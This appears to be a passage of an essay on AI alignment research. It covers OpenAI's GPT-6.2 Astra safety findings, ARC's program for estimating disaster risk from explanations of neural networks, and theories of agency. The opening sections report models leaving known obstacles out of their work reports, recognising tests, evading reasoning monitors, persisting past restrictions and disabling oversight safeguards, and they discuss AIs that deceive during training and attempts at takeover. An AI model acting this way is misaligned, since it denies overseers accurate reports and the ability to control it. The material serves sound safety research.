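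GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor released less than two months later, gives some indication of how much OpenAI repaired. OpenAI describes its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

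That is close to one of the faults OpenAI cited for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still be better than the one OpenAI withheld. But it was worse in this respect than the model customers already had, and OpenAI released it. The company had fixed enough to meet its own standards for release, but had not fully removed the problem.

The tests have also become harder to rely on. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The commentary in thezvi concludes that similar scores probably mean developers are losing ground, because a model that recognizes tests can do well on them without behaving as well elsewhere. It grants that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both the model's reasoning and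 its actions.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. If, to use invented figures, the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's bad actions and only 45% of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved with no improvement in behavior. Astra may well behave better, but the number of flags can't show that unless someone also measures how many bad actions the monitor misses.

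We would expect this pattern if Yudkowsky's argument about detectors were right, but it is weak evidence for his explanation. A model might also become harder to monitor because it is more capable or because it writes down less of its reasoning. These results don't show that OpenAI's training selected for evading the monitors.

Some of the behavior would also be hard to train away without losing something useful. OpenAI describes an internal model that could pursue a goal over a long period. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user. The same persistence is valuable on a difficult research problem. Developers therefore need to teach the model which obstacles to respect, including kinds it hasn't met before, and penalizing persistence in general won't do that.

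Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* reports two further incidents in October involving OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI then blocked the specific behavior and began analyzing whether its agents have a wider tendency to avoid oversight.

On persuading others to stop, Bloomberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both said it would make sense to pace development. But they are competing intensely for business customers, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. OpenAI has paused training twice, once for two weeks and once for 11 days. It ended both pauses when it judged its own safeguards good enough, with no general agreement on what a competitor would have to show before resuming.

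### Repairing failures that people already know about

The prospects are better for failures that researchers have identified and can measure. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers, AI systems that do research work, mitigated ten alignment failures. In an earlier Anthropic experiment with reward hacking, telling the model that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehavior. These results suggest that developers can do something useful with a diagnosis. If AI systems can do more of this work, developers may be able to repair many more faults during a short pause.

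But researchers can repair a known failure this way only if they can recognize it and tell whether a change has helped. An anomaly detector may flag a single case, leaving them with no name for the problem and no reliable test for it. Even a repair that passes every available test may have taught the model to pass the tests without fixing the problem, as in the example with 100 models.

Yudkowsky expects many failures to arrive too late for this kind of work. He thinks a superintelligent AI will at some point behave well in order to deceive its developers. Knowing nothing else, he guesses that this problem would appear about halfway through the sequence of such problems, so about half of them would first show up in an AI that was already trying to look aligned. Nobody has written the list of problems, so the figure means very little by itself. The order still matters, because people can repair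 only the failures they can find.

He accepts that developers might produce later problems early, in the laboratory, and practice on them. They would have to predict the problems correctly, produce them in a realistic enough form, and find solutions that still worked when the real problems appeared. Anthropic's results make the last step look more achievable for problems that researchers have already produced, but they provide much less evidence about whether researchers would predict the right problems.

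### Training on predicted behavior

Christiano largely accepts the complaint about detection. He considers evaluations and interpretability important, but writes that if they reveal misalignment, "we may not have great responses available". Developers could try harder to shape how training generalizes or to prevent malicious behavior, and use the failure they had seen to improve both. More effort on these methods might eventually stop helping. Slowing down would also become harder over time.

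ARC's answer is to use explanations earlier, during training, without waiting for a model to do something alarming. An ordinary loss can't distinguish a trustworthy network from a deceptive one that behaves the same way in training. ARC's loss would add a prediction, computed from an explanation of the network, of how it would behave in situations developers can't reproduce:

total loss = training loss + λ × estimated chance of disaster

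Suppose two networks have the same training loss of 0.20. One is honest in general, and the other tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Software analyzes the weights and estimates the chance of a disaster at one in a million for the honest network and one in 100 for the other. With λ set at 10, the total loss is 0.20001 for the honest network and 0.30 for the deceptive one. Because of this added penalty, gradient descent will tend to change the deceptive network, even though it has never told a lie that anyone could observe.

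If this worked, it would answer Yudkowsky's complaint that a diagnosis doesn't show anyone how to build a better AI. Developers would use the estimate while building the AI, and they could do the same with the next, more capable model if they could explain it too.

The estimate wouldn't have to describe the AI's motives. A commenter under *Returning to ARC* asked Christiano what an explanation would look like for an AI that plays chess. He replied that it should let people predict the AI's win rate using less computation than playing the games would take. If the AI had decided not to play well in certain positions, the predicted chance of winning there would be lower. The explanation would have to account for how trying affects the result, even though the word "trying" would never appear in the output.

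He suggests handling a takeover the same way. Developers could have the software estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident. That estimate should rise sharply when an AI starts trying to take over, even though no one has told the software what a takeover is or asked it to look for bad intentions.

An AI might take over so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano responds by asking what a more demanding investigation would find, one in which people shut down every AI and investigate when the evidence would be most damaging. The software would estimate the findings, so nobody would have to carry out the investigation. He thinks getting answers to questions like this would require solving the core difficulties of alignment, and he still calls the approach "far from bulletproof".

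The estimate is also a detector, and training would optimize against it. Another commenter asked why a model that games behavioral tests wouldn't learn to game the explanation instead. Christiano answered that a hostile model can behave during training exactly like the model its developers want, but a loss based on its mechanism can still penalize reasoning that would lead to bad behavior later. He would test any proposed algorithm against cases in which a model pursues a low loss so that it can take over afterwards.

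This is a good answer to one version of Yudkowsky's argument. Behaving well in training isn't enough to get a good estimate, because the estimate also covers situations outside training. But gradient descent could still move the network toward a form of bad behavior that the estimate misses. In the example above, if the software mistakenly gave the deceptive network a chance of one in a million, both networks would have the same total loss again. The argument loses its force only if such errors are so rare, or so hard to find, that a powerful search doesn't reach one. ARC hopes to achieve this with explanations that account for everything the network has learned, but it can't yet find such explanations even for the simplest networks it studies.

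A third commenter thinks the difficulty begins before anyone looks for an explanation, because whether an AI has acted well depends on what people meant, what they had authorized, and how the action affected others. The same act can be helpful in one setting and manipulative in another, so no amount of information about the weights can determine which differences between settings matter. The commenter accepts that explanations could provide strong assurance that an AI follows narrower rules, such as not using forbidden data or not taking an irreversible step without permission.

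Those narrower rules would have been useful in 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorization is much easier to specify than a general failure to serve human purposes. A loss that predicted Astra's failure could have helped OpenAI before the tests revealed it. No one has supplied the definition needed to predict a disaster that unfolds over many years. One reader asked whether the whole agenda assumes we can tell which short-term behavior leads to long-term catastrophe.

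Christiano describes the work in three stages. ARC is currently trying to explain computations whose outcomes have exact definitions, and it plans to move on to things people can observe, which are still fairly easy to define. The hardest stage is referring to something hidden, such as the diamond itself, as the cause of what appears on camera. He has ideas about why that should be possible, but he says they are far from complete.

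## How far explanations of neural networks have been formalized

ARC wants to use an explanation of an AI's network to estimate the chance that the AI will cause a disaster. To do this, it needs a definition of "explanation" exact enough for a program to use, and it has been working on one since at least 2022. In 2025 it took up the more concrete goal of using a network's weights to predict its average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, with the same amount of computation.

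### Why proof is too strict

A proof would be the most reliable kind of explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) discusses a project in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to find the largest number in a list. They proved lower limits on its accuracy. One proof checks every possible input, which takes the longest and gives the tightest limit. A trivial proof shows only that the network is right at least 0% of the time. Between these extremes, the researchers could shorten a proof by using what they understood about the network, but the shorter proofs gave looser limits.

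ARC doesn't think proofs will work for large networks, because a proof has to account for every way the parts might interact. Suppose that 10,000 interactions could each shift the output by 0.001 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would shift the output by 10. If the interactions are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about 0.1.

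A proof that used the smaller figure would have to show that the interactions are unrelated, and proving that something has no hidden pattern is very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone would guess so.

A heuristic explanation assumes there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and it changes when someone points out more. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. For example, they might explain why a neuron detects curves by tracing its input to an earlier curve detector, without proving that no other neuron cancels the signal. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (ARC, 2022) looks for a formal version of this reasoning. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise.

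Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are a good example. Near a large number *n*, about one in ln *n* numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, this is about one in 13.8. If whether *n* is prime were unrelated to whether *n* + 2 is prime, the chance of both being prime near a million would be (1/13.8)², or about one in 191. Adding up 1/(ln *n*)² for every *n* from 2 to a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

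But the two numbers are related. If *n* is odd, so is *n* + 2, which doubles the estimate. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is 4/9, but for *n* and *n* + 2 it is only 1/3, so the estimate then falls by a quarter. Larger primes require smaller corrections.

| What the estimate takes into account | Twin prime pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| Only how common primes are | 6,247 |
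| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

The final estimate is within 1% of the actual count. The same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved. The table also shows a risk of such estimates, since the first correction made this one less accurate even though it reflected a better understanding of primes.

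ARC also wrote a heuristic explanation for the small transformer that Gross and his colleagues had studied. The explanation approximated the error terms instead of assuming the worst case, and so came much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did.

### Measuring what an explanation leaves unexplained

ARC needs a way to score explanations so that software can search for good ones. It proposes surprise accounting, which measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss.

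total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term grows each time the explanation relies on something that could easily have been different. This keeps people from explaining a pattern with a long list of special cases.

The Alignment Research Center works through an example of a circuit that combines eight TRUE or FALSE inputs using AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs.

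| What someone has noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss, which is one bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing that the gate is an OR reduces the surprise of each TRUE to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and the total for 256 of them to 106.25 bits. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit.

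The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, and they match wire for wire. In the eight pairs of wires nearest the inputs, exactly one of the two wires has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both have one or neither does. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to disagree, which raises the estimated chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%, an improvement that barely justifies the 15 bits.

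The last step reduces the surprise much more. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which add seven bits to the explanation. Together with the NOT gates, they make the bottom half the exact opposite of the top, so one of the two halves is always true and no surprise remains.

ARC could stop there because it had built the circuit this way and knew there was nothing else to find. For a trained network, it would compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Nobody knows the exact amount of selection for a trained network, though it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

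Under surprise accounting, a list of the facts a network has memorized is also a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### The no-coincidence principle

All of this assumes that an explanation exists. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses the name "no-coincidence principle" for the idea that a striking mathematical pattern always has a reason. ARC goes further and conjectures that the reason, written in a suitable language, is not much longer than a description of the pattern.

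The Alignment Research Center applies the idea to reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input, so the circuit only shuffles the possible strings of bits. If a random circuit on *N* bits behaves like a random shuffle, it leaves every string unchanged with probability 1/(2^*N*)!, or about one in 21 trillion for four bits. Anyone who found a circuit that did this would look for a reason, such as its second half undoing its first.

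In 2025, Eric Neyman of ARC proposed a version precise enough to be true or false. It concerns reversible circuits on 3*n* bits for which no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. When *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. In a random circuit, each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The chance that none do is roughly *e*⁻¹⁰²⁴.

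Neyman conjectured that a fast program could check explanations of this property. For every circuit that has the property, some reasonably short piece of advice would make the program accept it, but no advice would do so for 99% of random circuits. The program doesn't have to be a proof checker, because it may wrongly accept a few circuits. Similarly, AI developers would like to know why a network never produces a certain kind of output.

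The conjecture is only that the advice exists, and finding it may be much harder. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so well that reading the code reveals nothing practical beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could hide its workings like this, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. This is why ARC wants to watch a network during training.

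Matolcsi finds the principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible. He is more worried about the formal language, because mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for a very long time without anyone creating one for them, and he thinks creating one would be a revolution in mathematics. He reports that by the time he wrote, ARC had put this general project on hold to concentrate on neural networks.

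### Estimating instead of sampling

People usually estimate how often a network does something by running it on many random inputs and counting. But an event with probability *p* takes about 1/*p* samples to appear. If a failure happens once in a million runs, a million samples give only a 63% chance of seeing it, while a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures.

Rare failures can also become common when conditions change. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of an AI that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

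The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how knowledge of a network's structure could help estimate the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose a disaster happens exactly when three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of disaster is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Developers could estimate the three chances separately with about three million samples, but they would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe the disaster itself.

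Most of the structure in a network will be far more complicated. ARC expects an explanation to be as large as the network, and an algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the estimate.

ARC wants the algorithm to be "mechanistic", but has no formal definition of the word. Roughly, the algorithm must work from the network's structure, without extrapolating from the cases it has examined to the rest. Suppose an explanation predicts an average output of 0 and gives no other information, and the algorithm then finds 100 inputs that produce 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for those 100 inputs and keep the prediction of 0 for the rest. With 20-bit inputs, its estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001.

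This rule looks perverse if the network really always outputs 1. ARC answers that such a network must have a short explanation, and that the algorithm should need that explanation before changing its estimate so much. The rule makes more sense for an AI that may behave well only when people test it.

The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic algorithms can do as well as sampling. For any type of network and any setting of its weights, there should be an explanation, about as long as the weights or shorter, that lets an algorithm achieve the following in roughly the time it takes to run the network *N* times:

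average squared error ≤ (average variance of the network's output) / *N*

This is the error that *N* random samples would give. An explanation could trivially succeed by stating the answer, so ARC requires the algorithm to answer a family of randomly chosen questions about the network.

Matching the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare disasters. In the example where the chance of disaster is 10⁻¹⁸, the variance is also about 10⁻¹⁸. If *N* is a million, the formula allows a squared error of 10⁻²⁴, which is an error of about 10⁻¹², a million times larger than that chance. Even an algorithm that always output zero would meet this limit.

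ARC is counting on an algorithm that can match sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they contain so much structure that the algorithm can use. This is plausible, but the principle doesn't guarantee it.

The principle also does not provide a way to find the explanation. A stronger version adds a second algorithm that monitors training and builds the explanation in about the time training takes. This would roughly double the computation needed for training, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

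### Networks with random weights

ARC has made the most progress on untrained networks. For example, a single neuron's average output can be calculated without sampling. Suppose a neuron multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4, adds the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive or zero if it isn't. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard bell curve, the sum follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The neuron's average output is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.29.

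The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer independent and don't follow bell curves. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, carries a summary of the numbers from layer to layer. The simplest summary contains only averages. The next level adds how much the numbers vary and how they vary together, and higher levels describe how far they depart from a bell curve. Each level makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

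Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this to multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which are simple networks that pass numbers through one layer after another. For a network with *n* neurons per layer, they compared the computation needed to reach a squared error of about ε²:

| Method | Computation grows in proportion to |
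|---|---|
| Sampling | *n*² / ε² |
| Best version of cumulant propagation | *n* / ε² |

So the advantage grows with the width of the network. The proof of this applies to networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, when ε is small enough. It covers the average over random weights, so the method could still do badly on individual networks.

In experiments, Wu and colleagues used the more common kind of neuron, which replaces negative numbers with zero. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their algorithms beat sampling across budgets that varied by a factor of ten million. At some budgets, the algorithms' error was less than a hundredth of sampling's. Their advantage grew for rarer events, which is encouraging for ARC's plan. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train one network to imitate another without running either on sample inputs.

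Errors could be larger in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, relative to the variance, is at most a constant times (*L*/*n*)^*K*, where *L* is the number of hidden layers and *K* is the highest level of summary. If *K* is 3, doubling the depth would raise this limit eightfold.

ARC has also matched sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating how likely a random logical formula is to be true. It expects random recurrent networks to be much harder. These networks apply the same weights repeatedly, so complicated structure can arise by chance, even without training.

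In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, opened a competition to improve on these methods. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes random networks as the first step toward trained ones and says that even this step "remains incomplete". Contestants write a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. They may use any method, including sampling. According to AIcrowd, the prizes are $80,000 for the best scores and $20,000 for the best algorithmic idea, and the final ranking will use networks that contestants haven't seen.

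ARC's warm-up round used networks with eight layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the first phase used 32 layers of 256 neurons and the second uses 16 layers of 1,024, with submissions due by October 17, 2026. Contestants in the second phase can use up to 2⁴¹ operations per network. If each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation, that is enough to run a network on about 65,000 random inputs, so contestants have to beat a fairly accurate sampling estimate.

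### Small trained networks

Training makes an AI useful or dangerous, and so far the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can explain only very small trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) presents networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest network ARC discusses has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the position of the smaller one. ARC worked out a perfect version by hand, in which two neurons update their values as the network reads the list. If the list is 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, then 2 and 0 after the second. The network gives the first position a score of 2 and the second a score of −2, so it correctly outputs the first. In general, the gap between the scores depends on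 which number is larger and by how much.

The trained network does almost the same thing, but two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2¹¹. It therefore makes mistakes only when its two input numbers are nearly equal. ARC calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000 from the weights, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, which plausibly matches the amount of selection in training, so ARC is fairly comfortable saying it fully understands this network.

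ARC roughly matched sampling on a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers, and thinks it more or less fully understands that network. It couldn't do this for a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found that one of the larger network's 16 neurons approximately tracks the largest number up to the step before last, and it identified what several others do. It used these ideas to build an even larger network by hand that was right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's neurons have tangled connections that ARC couldn't interpret, and the small errors in its approximations added up.

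The Alignment Research Center (ARC) learned enough from this network to design a better one, but not enough to calculate how often the original is right. Sampling does this easily, since ten thousand random lists would give the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on this network or on most of the larger ones in the collection.

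Even the successes relied on people examining small networks piece by piece. For the ten-parameter network, ARC checked every region in which the output follows a simple formula. The number of such regions grows exponentially in deeper networks. ARC considers this work a warm-up for an algorithm that would find explanations by itself. This is probably why ARC claims to understand the smallest networks, while Christiano commented under *Returning to ARC* that "we can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks". He said that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone, and that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

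ARC has also studied two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer. In 2025 it reported substantial progress but no complete solution. The researcher who described the agenda in 2026 writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem that requires identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. He says good small examples would be a huge win and "continued failure will be a huge red flag". As of September 28, 2026, ARC's website listed no newer post than his.

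Whether a network has been trained matters more than its size. Cumulant propagation can handle a random network with hundreds of thousands of weights because the departures from a bell curve are usually small and the method can ignore most of them. Training can make those departures important. The algorithm in ARC's approach needs explanations of where this has happened, but ARC has no general way to find them.

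### Facts that a network can only learn from data

AlgZoo's inputs have an exact definition. A language model, however, learns from text that people wrote, which contains empirical regularities that nobody could derive from the weights. Matolcsi's example is that GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". The reasons lie in history and politics, and nothing inside the network explains it further.

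Matolcsi considers these regularities the biggest threat to ARC's search for explanations. If ARC leaves them unexplained, it has to stop "the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to" from counting as one of them. That sentence may describe the training data well, but it would also describe an AI that was only pretending. He didn't see how ARC could separate the regularities it can safely leave unexplained from ones like this. Another ARC researcher first thought ARC might avoid the question for a while, then conceded that it would come up in any realistic use, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data.

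Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC had changed its mind about what needs explaining. In 2025, it expected to leave some logical facts unexplained, such as a chess queen being worth about nine pawns. He agrees that this was alarming, because ARC could have left a model's honesty unexplained in the same way. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation alone. The rules of chess are exact, so software should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of beating a particular opponent.

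The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would learn facts about where the data come from by sampling, take them as given, and explain how the network behaves if they are true. For example, people can only learn how often users want homework help or relationship advice by counting. ARC treats the network's weights differently because training may have optimized them to look good to the network's developers, whereas nothing has optimized these frequencies to fool anyone.

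Christiano would keep good behavior off the list of given facts by preferring simple facts. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few of a network's parameters to represent, but the claim that "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, because stating it exactly requires describing the model. A procedure that prefers simple facts would therefore not take good behavior as given, and would have to derive it from how the network works.

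This is a good answer for facts about the model, but some dangerous assumptions are simple facts about the data. For instance, people may be able to check the AI's answers throughout training. An explanation based on this assumption could correctly predict good behavior in training without predicting what happens when people can no longer check. Developers would have to know that this assumption mattered and ask for a new estimate without it.

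AIs that use tools raise a similar problem. Matolcsi noted that an AI's success may depend on a working Python interpreter or on what the internet contains, neither of which is in its weights. Christiano would include learned facts about the AI's surroundings in the explanation, such as that its calculator gives accurate results. ARC would try to learn everything about those surroundings that helps predict how well the AI does, which should cover at least what the AI could have learned. Christiano says this part has received less attention, but he feels pretty good about it.

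### How to divide the effort of explaining

Even if ARC knew which facts needed an explanation, it wouldn't have enough computation to search for every explanation. Matolcsi imagines a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program that searched for the best explanation might use an enormous amount of computation rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity. It could use more than training did and run out before it reached the part of the network that produces plans to deceive people.

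The search would have to focus on what the AI knows, and Matolcsi wasn't sure this idea makes sense for the tiny networks ARC was studying. He considered a detector that could recognize catastrophic actions, so that the search could work backward from its alarms to the relevant parts of the network. But ARC had no plan for tracing these alarms back.

One defender of ARC replied that gradient descent already makes this kind of choice. As training lowers the loss, a language model learns to divide its capacity between memorizing facts and deriving them from general rules, without being told which facts to memorize. A search for explanations might learn to do the same. A critic in the same discussion objected that the search must reliably uncover scheming even if that does nothing to explain the model's performance, whereas a language model only has to learn what improves its predictions.

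Christiano's 2026 answer changes what an explanation is for. ARC used to imagine an estimator written G(*X*|π), where *X* is the quantity that people want to know and π is an explanation chosen for that question. It now imagines a family of estimators:

G_*m*(*X*|π)

Here *m* is the amount of computation the estimator may use. ARC would build one explanation π during training, to capture all the structure the network has learned, and then use it for many questions. The estimator would work out unstructured details as needed instead of storing them in π, and a larger *m* would let it work out more of them.

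*Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 inputs whose output depends on only ten of them. By chance, the circuit outputs 1 for 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten. The explanation π identifies the ten inputs because they are part of the circuit's structure, but omits the 49% because there is no reason behind it. With enough computation, the estimator finds the exact figure by checking all 1,024 settings. If it can check only 512, it assumes that half of the rest give a 1.

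For a random network, π can be empty and only *m* matters. For a structured network with a trillion parameters, Christiano hopes that an explanation with roughly a trillion parameters would be enough to answer typical questions. A very specific question that takes *n* bits to state might need up to *n* more bits of advice. Nobody would have to decide in advance which parts of the network to explain, so he thinks the problem of dividing the effort mostly disappears. The problem remains for facts about the outside world, because ARC still has to choose which ones to learn.

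This answers the example about gravity. If the model never connected apples with the Moon, the connection isn't part of what it learned, and π doesn't need to include it. The objection about scheming is also weaker, because π has to cover all the structure in the network, including structure that doesn't improve performance. But covering everything is a much larger task than explaining selected behavior. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the agenda look "a lot more ambitious" and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. At those steps, ARC still can't explain a network with 432 parameters.

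His answer also leaves open how accurate the estimates would be for the most important questions. How likely an AI is to try to take over is not a typical question about it, and someone or something would have to find the additional advice. The estimator might need a very large *m* before a rare disaster affected its estimate. Training against the estimate favors networks for which the estimate is too low, while the matching sampling principle limits only the average error.

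Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond to Christiano's update. Christiano thinks ARC could test its approach to real-world data fairly quickly once it can explain networks in exactly defined settings, such as a chess game or a Python interpreter. If the research program is going to fail, he thinks it will probably fail in those settings too.

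## Whether a theory of agency is needed, and which theory is easier to build

ARC hopes to estimate how likely an AI is to cause a disaster without defining what it means for an AI to have a goal. Researchers in agent foundations think someone has to supply that definition. With a good definition, developers could look inside an AI for its goals and plans, and still find them after its concepts or design changed.

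### What a theory of agency would supply

In a comment under Soares's 2022 essay, Wentworth gave two requirements for interpretability tools that could survive a sharp left turn. The tools must keep working, without much new work each time, when the architecture, the training method or the AI's own concepts change. They must also connect the structures they find to something people understand, such as a search process or a concept of some object in the world. Today's probes do badly on the first requirement because engineers often have to refit them after ordinary fine-tuning. A theorem about every system of a certain kind would cover future AIs as well as current ones.

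The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It needs unlimited computing power, and nothing in its environment can change how it reasons. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on. Such an agent is smaller than the world, so its model has to leave things out. It also consists of parts that may work against each other and that it can alter. For example, someone deciding whether to drink before an exam has to predict how the drink will affect their own thinking.

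An AI that redesigns itself would face such choices constantly, so a theory that leaves them out can't predict what happens to the AI's goals. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state AIXI's failures exactly and prove that they occur. They focus on a variant of AIXI that treats the agent's actions and observations as a single sequence to predict. Their work helps show where the old definition fails, but there is still no replacement. Christiano has contributed to this research himself, co-writing a 2015 paper on reflective oracles, a tool for modeling agents that reason about each other. Demski and Garrabrant cite that paper.

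Wentworth proposed another route in *Selection Theorems* (2021), starting with the question of what kind of thing a goal is. Theorists often represent goals with a utility function, which gives each outcome a score, but they disagree about whether the outcomes should be the results of bets, states of the world or whole histories of the world. Human goals seem to be about hidden variables in people's own models of the world. A selection theorem would show which kinds of goals and world models tend to be selected by evolution, training or market competition in a broad class of environments.

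How well an agent's way of representing the world works depends on the environment. *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a plain-language introduction, gives the example of an agent that represents the world as an array of pixels. This works well in Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything the agent needs to know, but it can be a poor choice elsewhere.

One existing argument shows why the form of a goal matters. In a standard setting, an agent that doesn't act as if it had a single utility function can end up worse off than it needed to be. If the agent also has an internal state, it can have several utility functions and still avoid this loss by accepting only trades that don't lower any of them. A person like this might refuse to swap a seaside holiday for a mountain one and also refuse the reverse. A tool that searched such an agent for a single utility function would be looking for the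 wrong thing. But the argument covers only this aspect of goals and gives almost no information about how a network would store them.

A good theory should also cover agents that look nothing like people. In episode 15 of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth discusses agency in financial markets and in *E. coli* bacteria, which find sugar without a brain.

Someone who reviewed the selection-theorem proposal a couple of years later liked it but had seen little research on it since. Another researcher doubts that "agent" is the right category, because training may produce powerful systems that don't fit it. If so, a theory of agency could miss some dangerous AIs. ARC's estimates wouldn't have this problem, because they concern what a system does, whether or not it counts as an agent.

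### A theorem about shared concepts

The critics want a way to follow a concept from one mind's ontology to another's. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this is guaranteed to be possible. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each have a model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model also contains a latent, Λ, which is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the observations. The theorem has two conditions:

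- Agreement: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- Mediation: each reasoner's latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once you know Λ, learning *X*₁ tells you nothing more about *X*₂.

In symbols, the second condition is

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Bob may use any latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be certain that his latent determines hers if and only if hers also has redundancy, meaning that she could work out her latent from either *X*₁ or *X*₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with both properties "natural".

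If Alice's latent is natural, each observation reveals it, so it is part of what the two observations share. Bob's latent captures everything they share, so it must determine hers. For the other direction, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₁ tells him nothing more about *X*₂ once he already knows it. Alice's latent must then follow from *X*₁. He could equally have used *X*₂, so hers must follow from that too.

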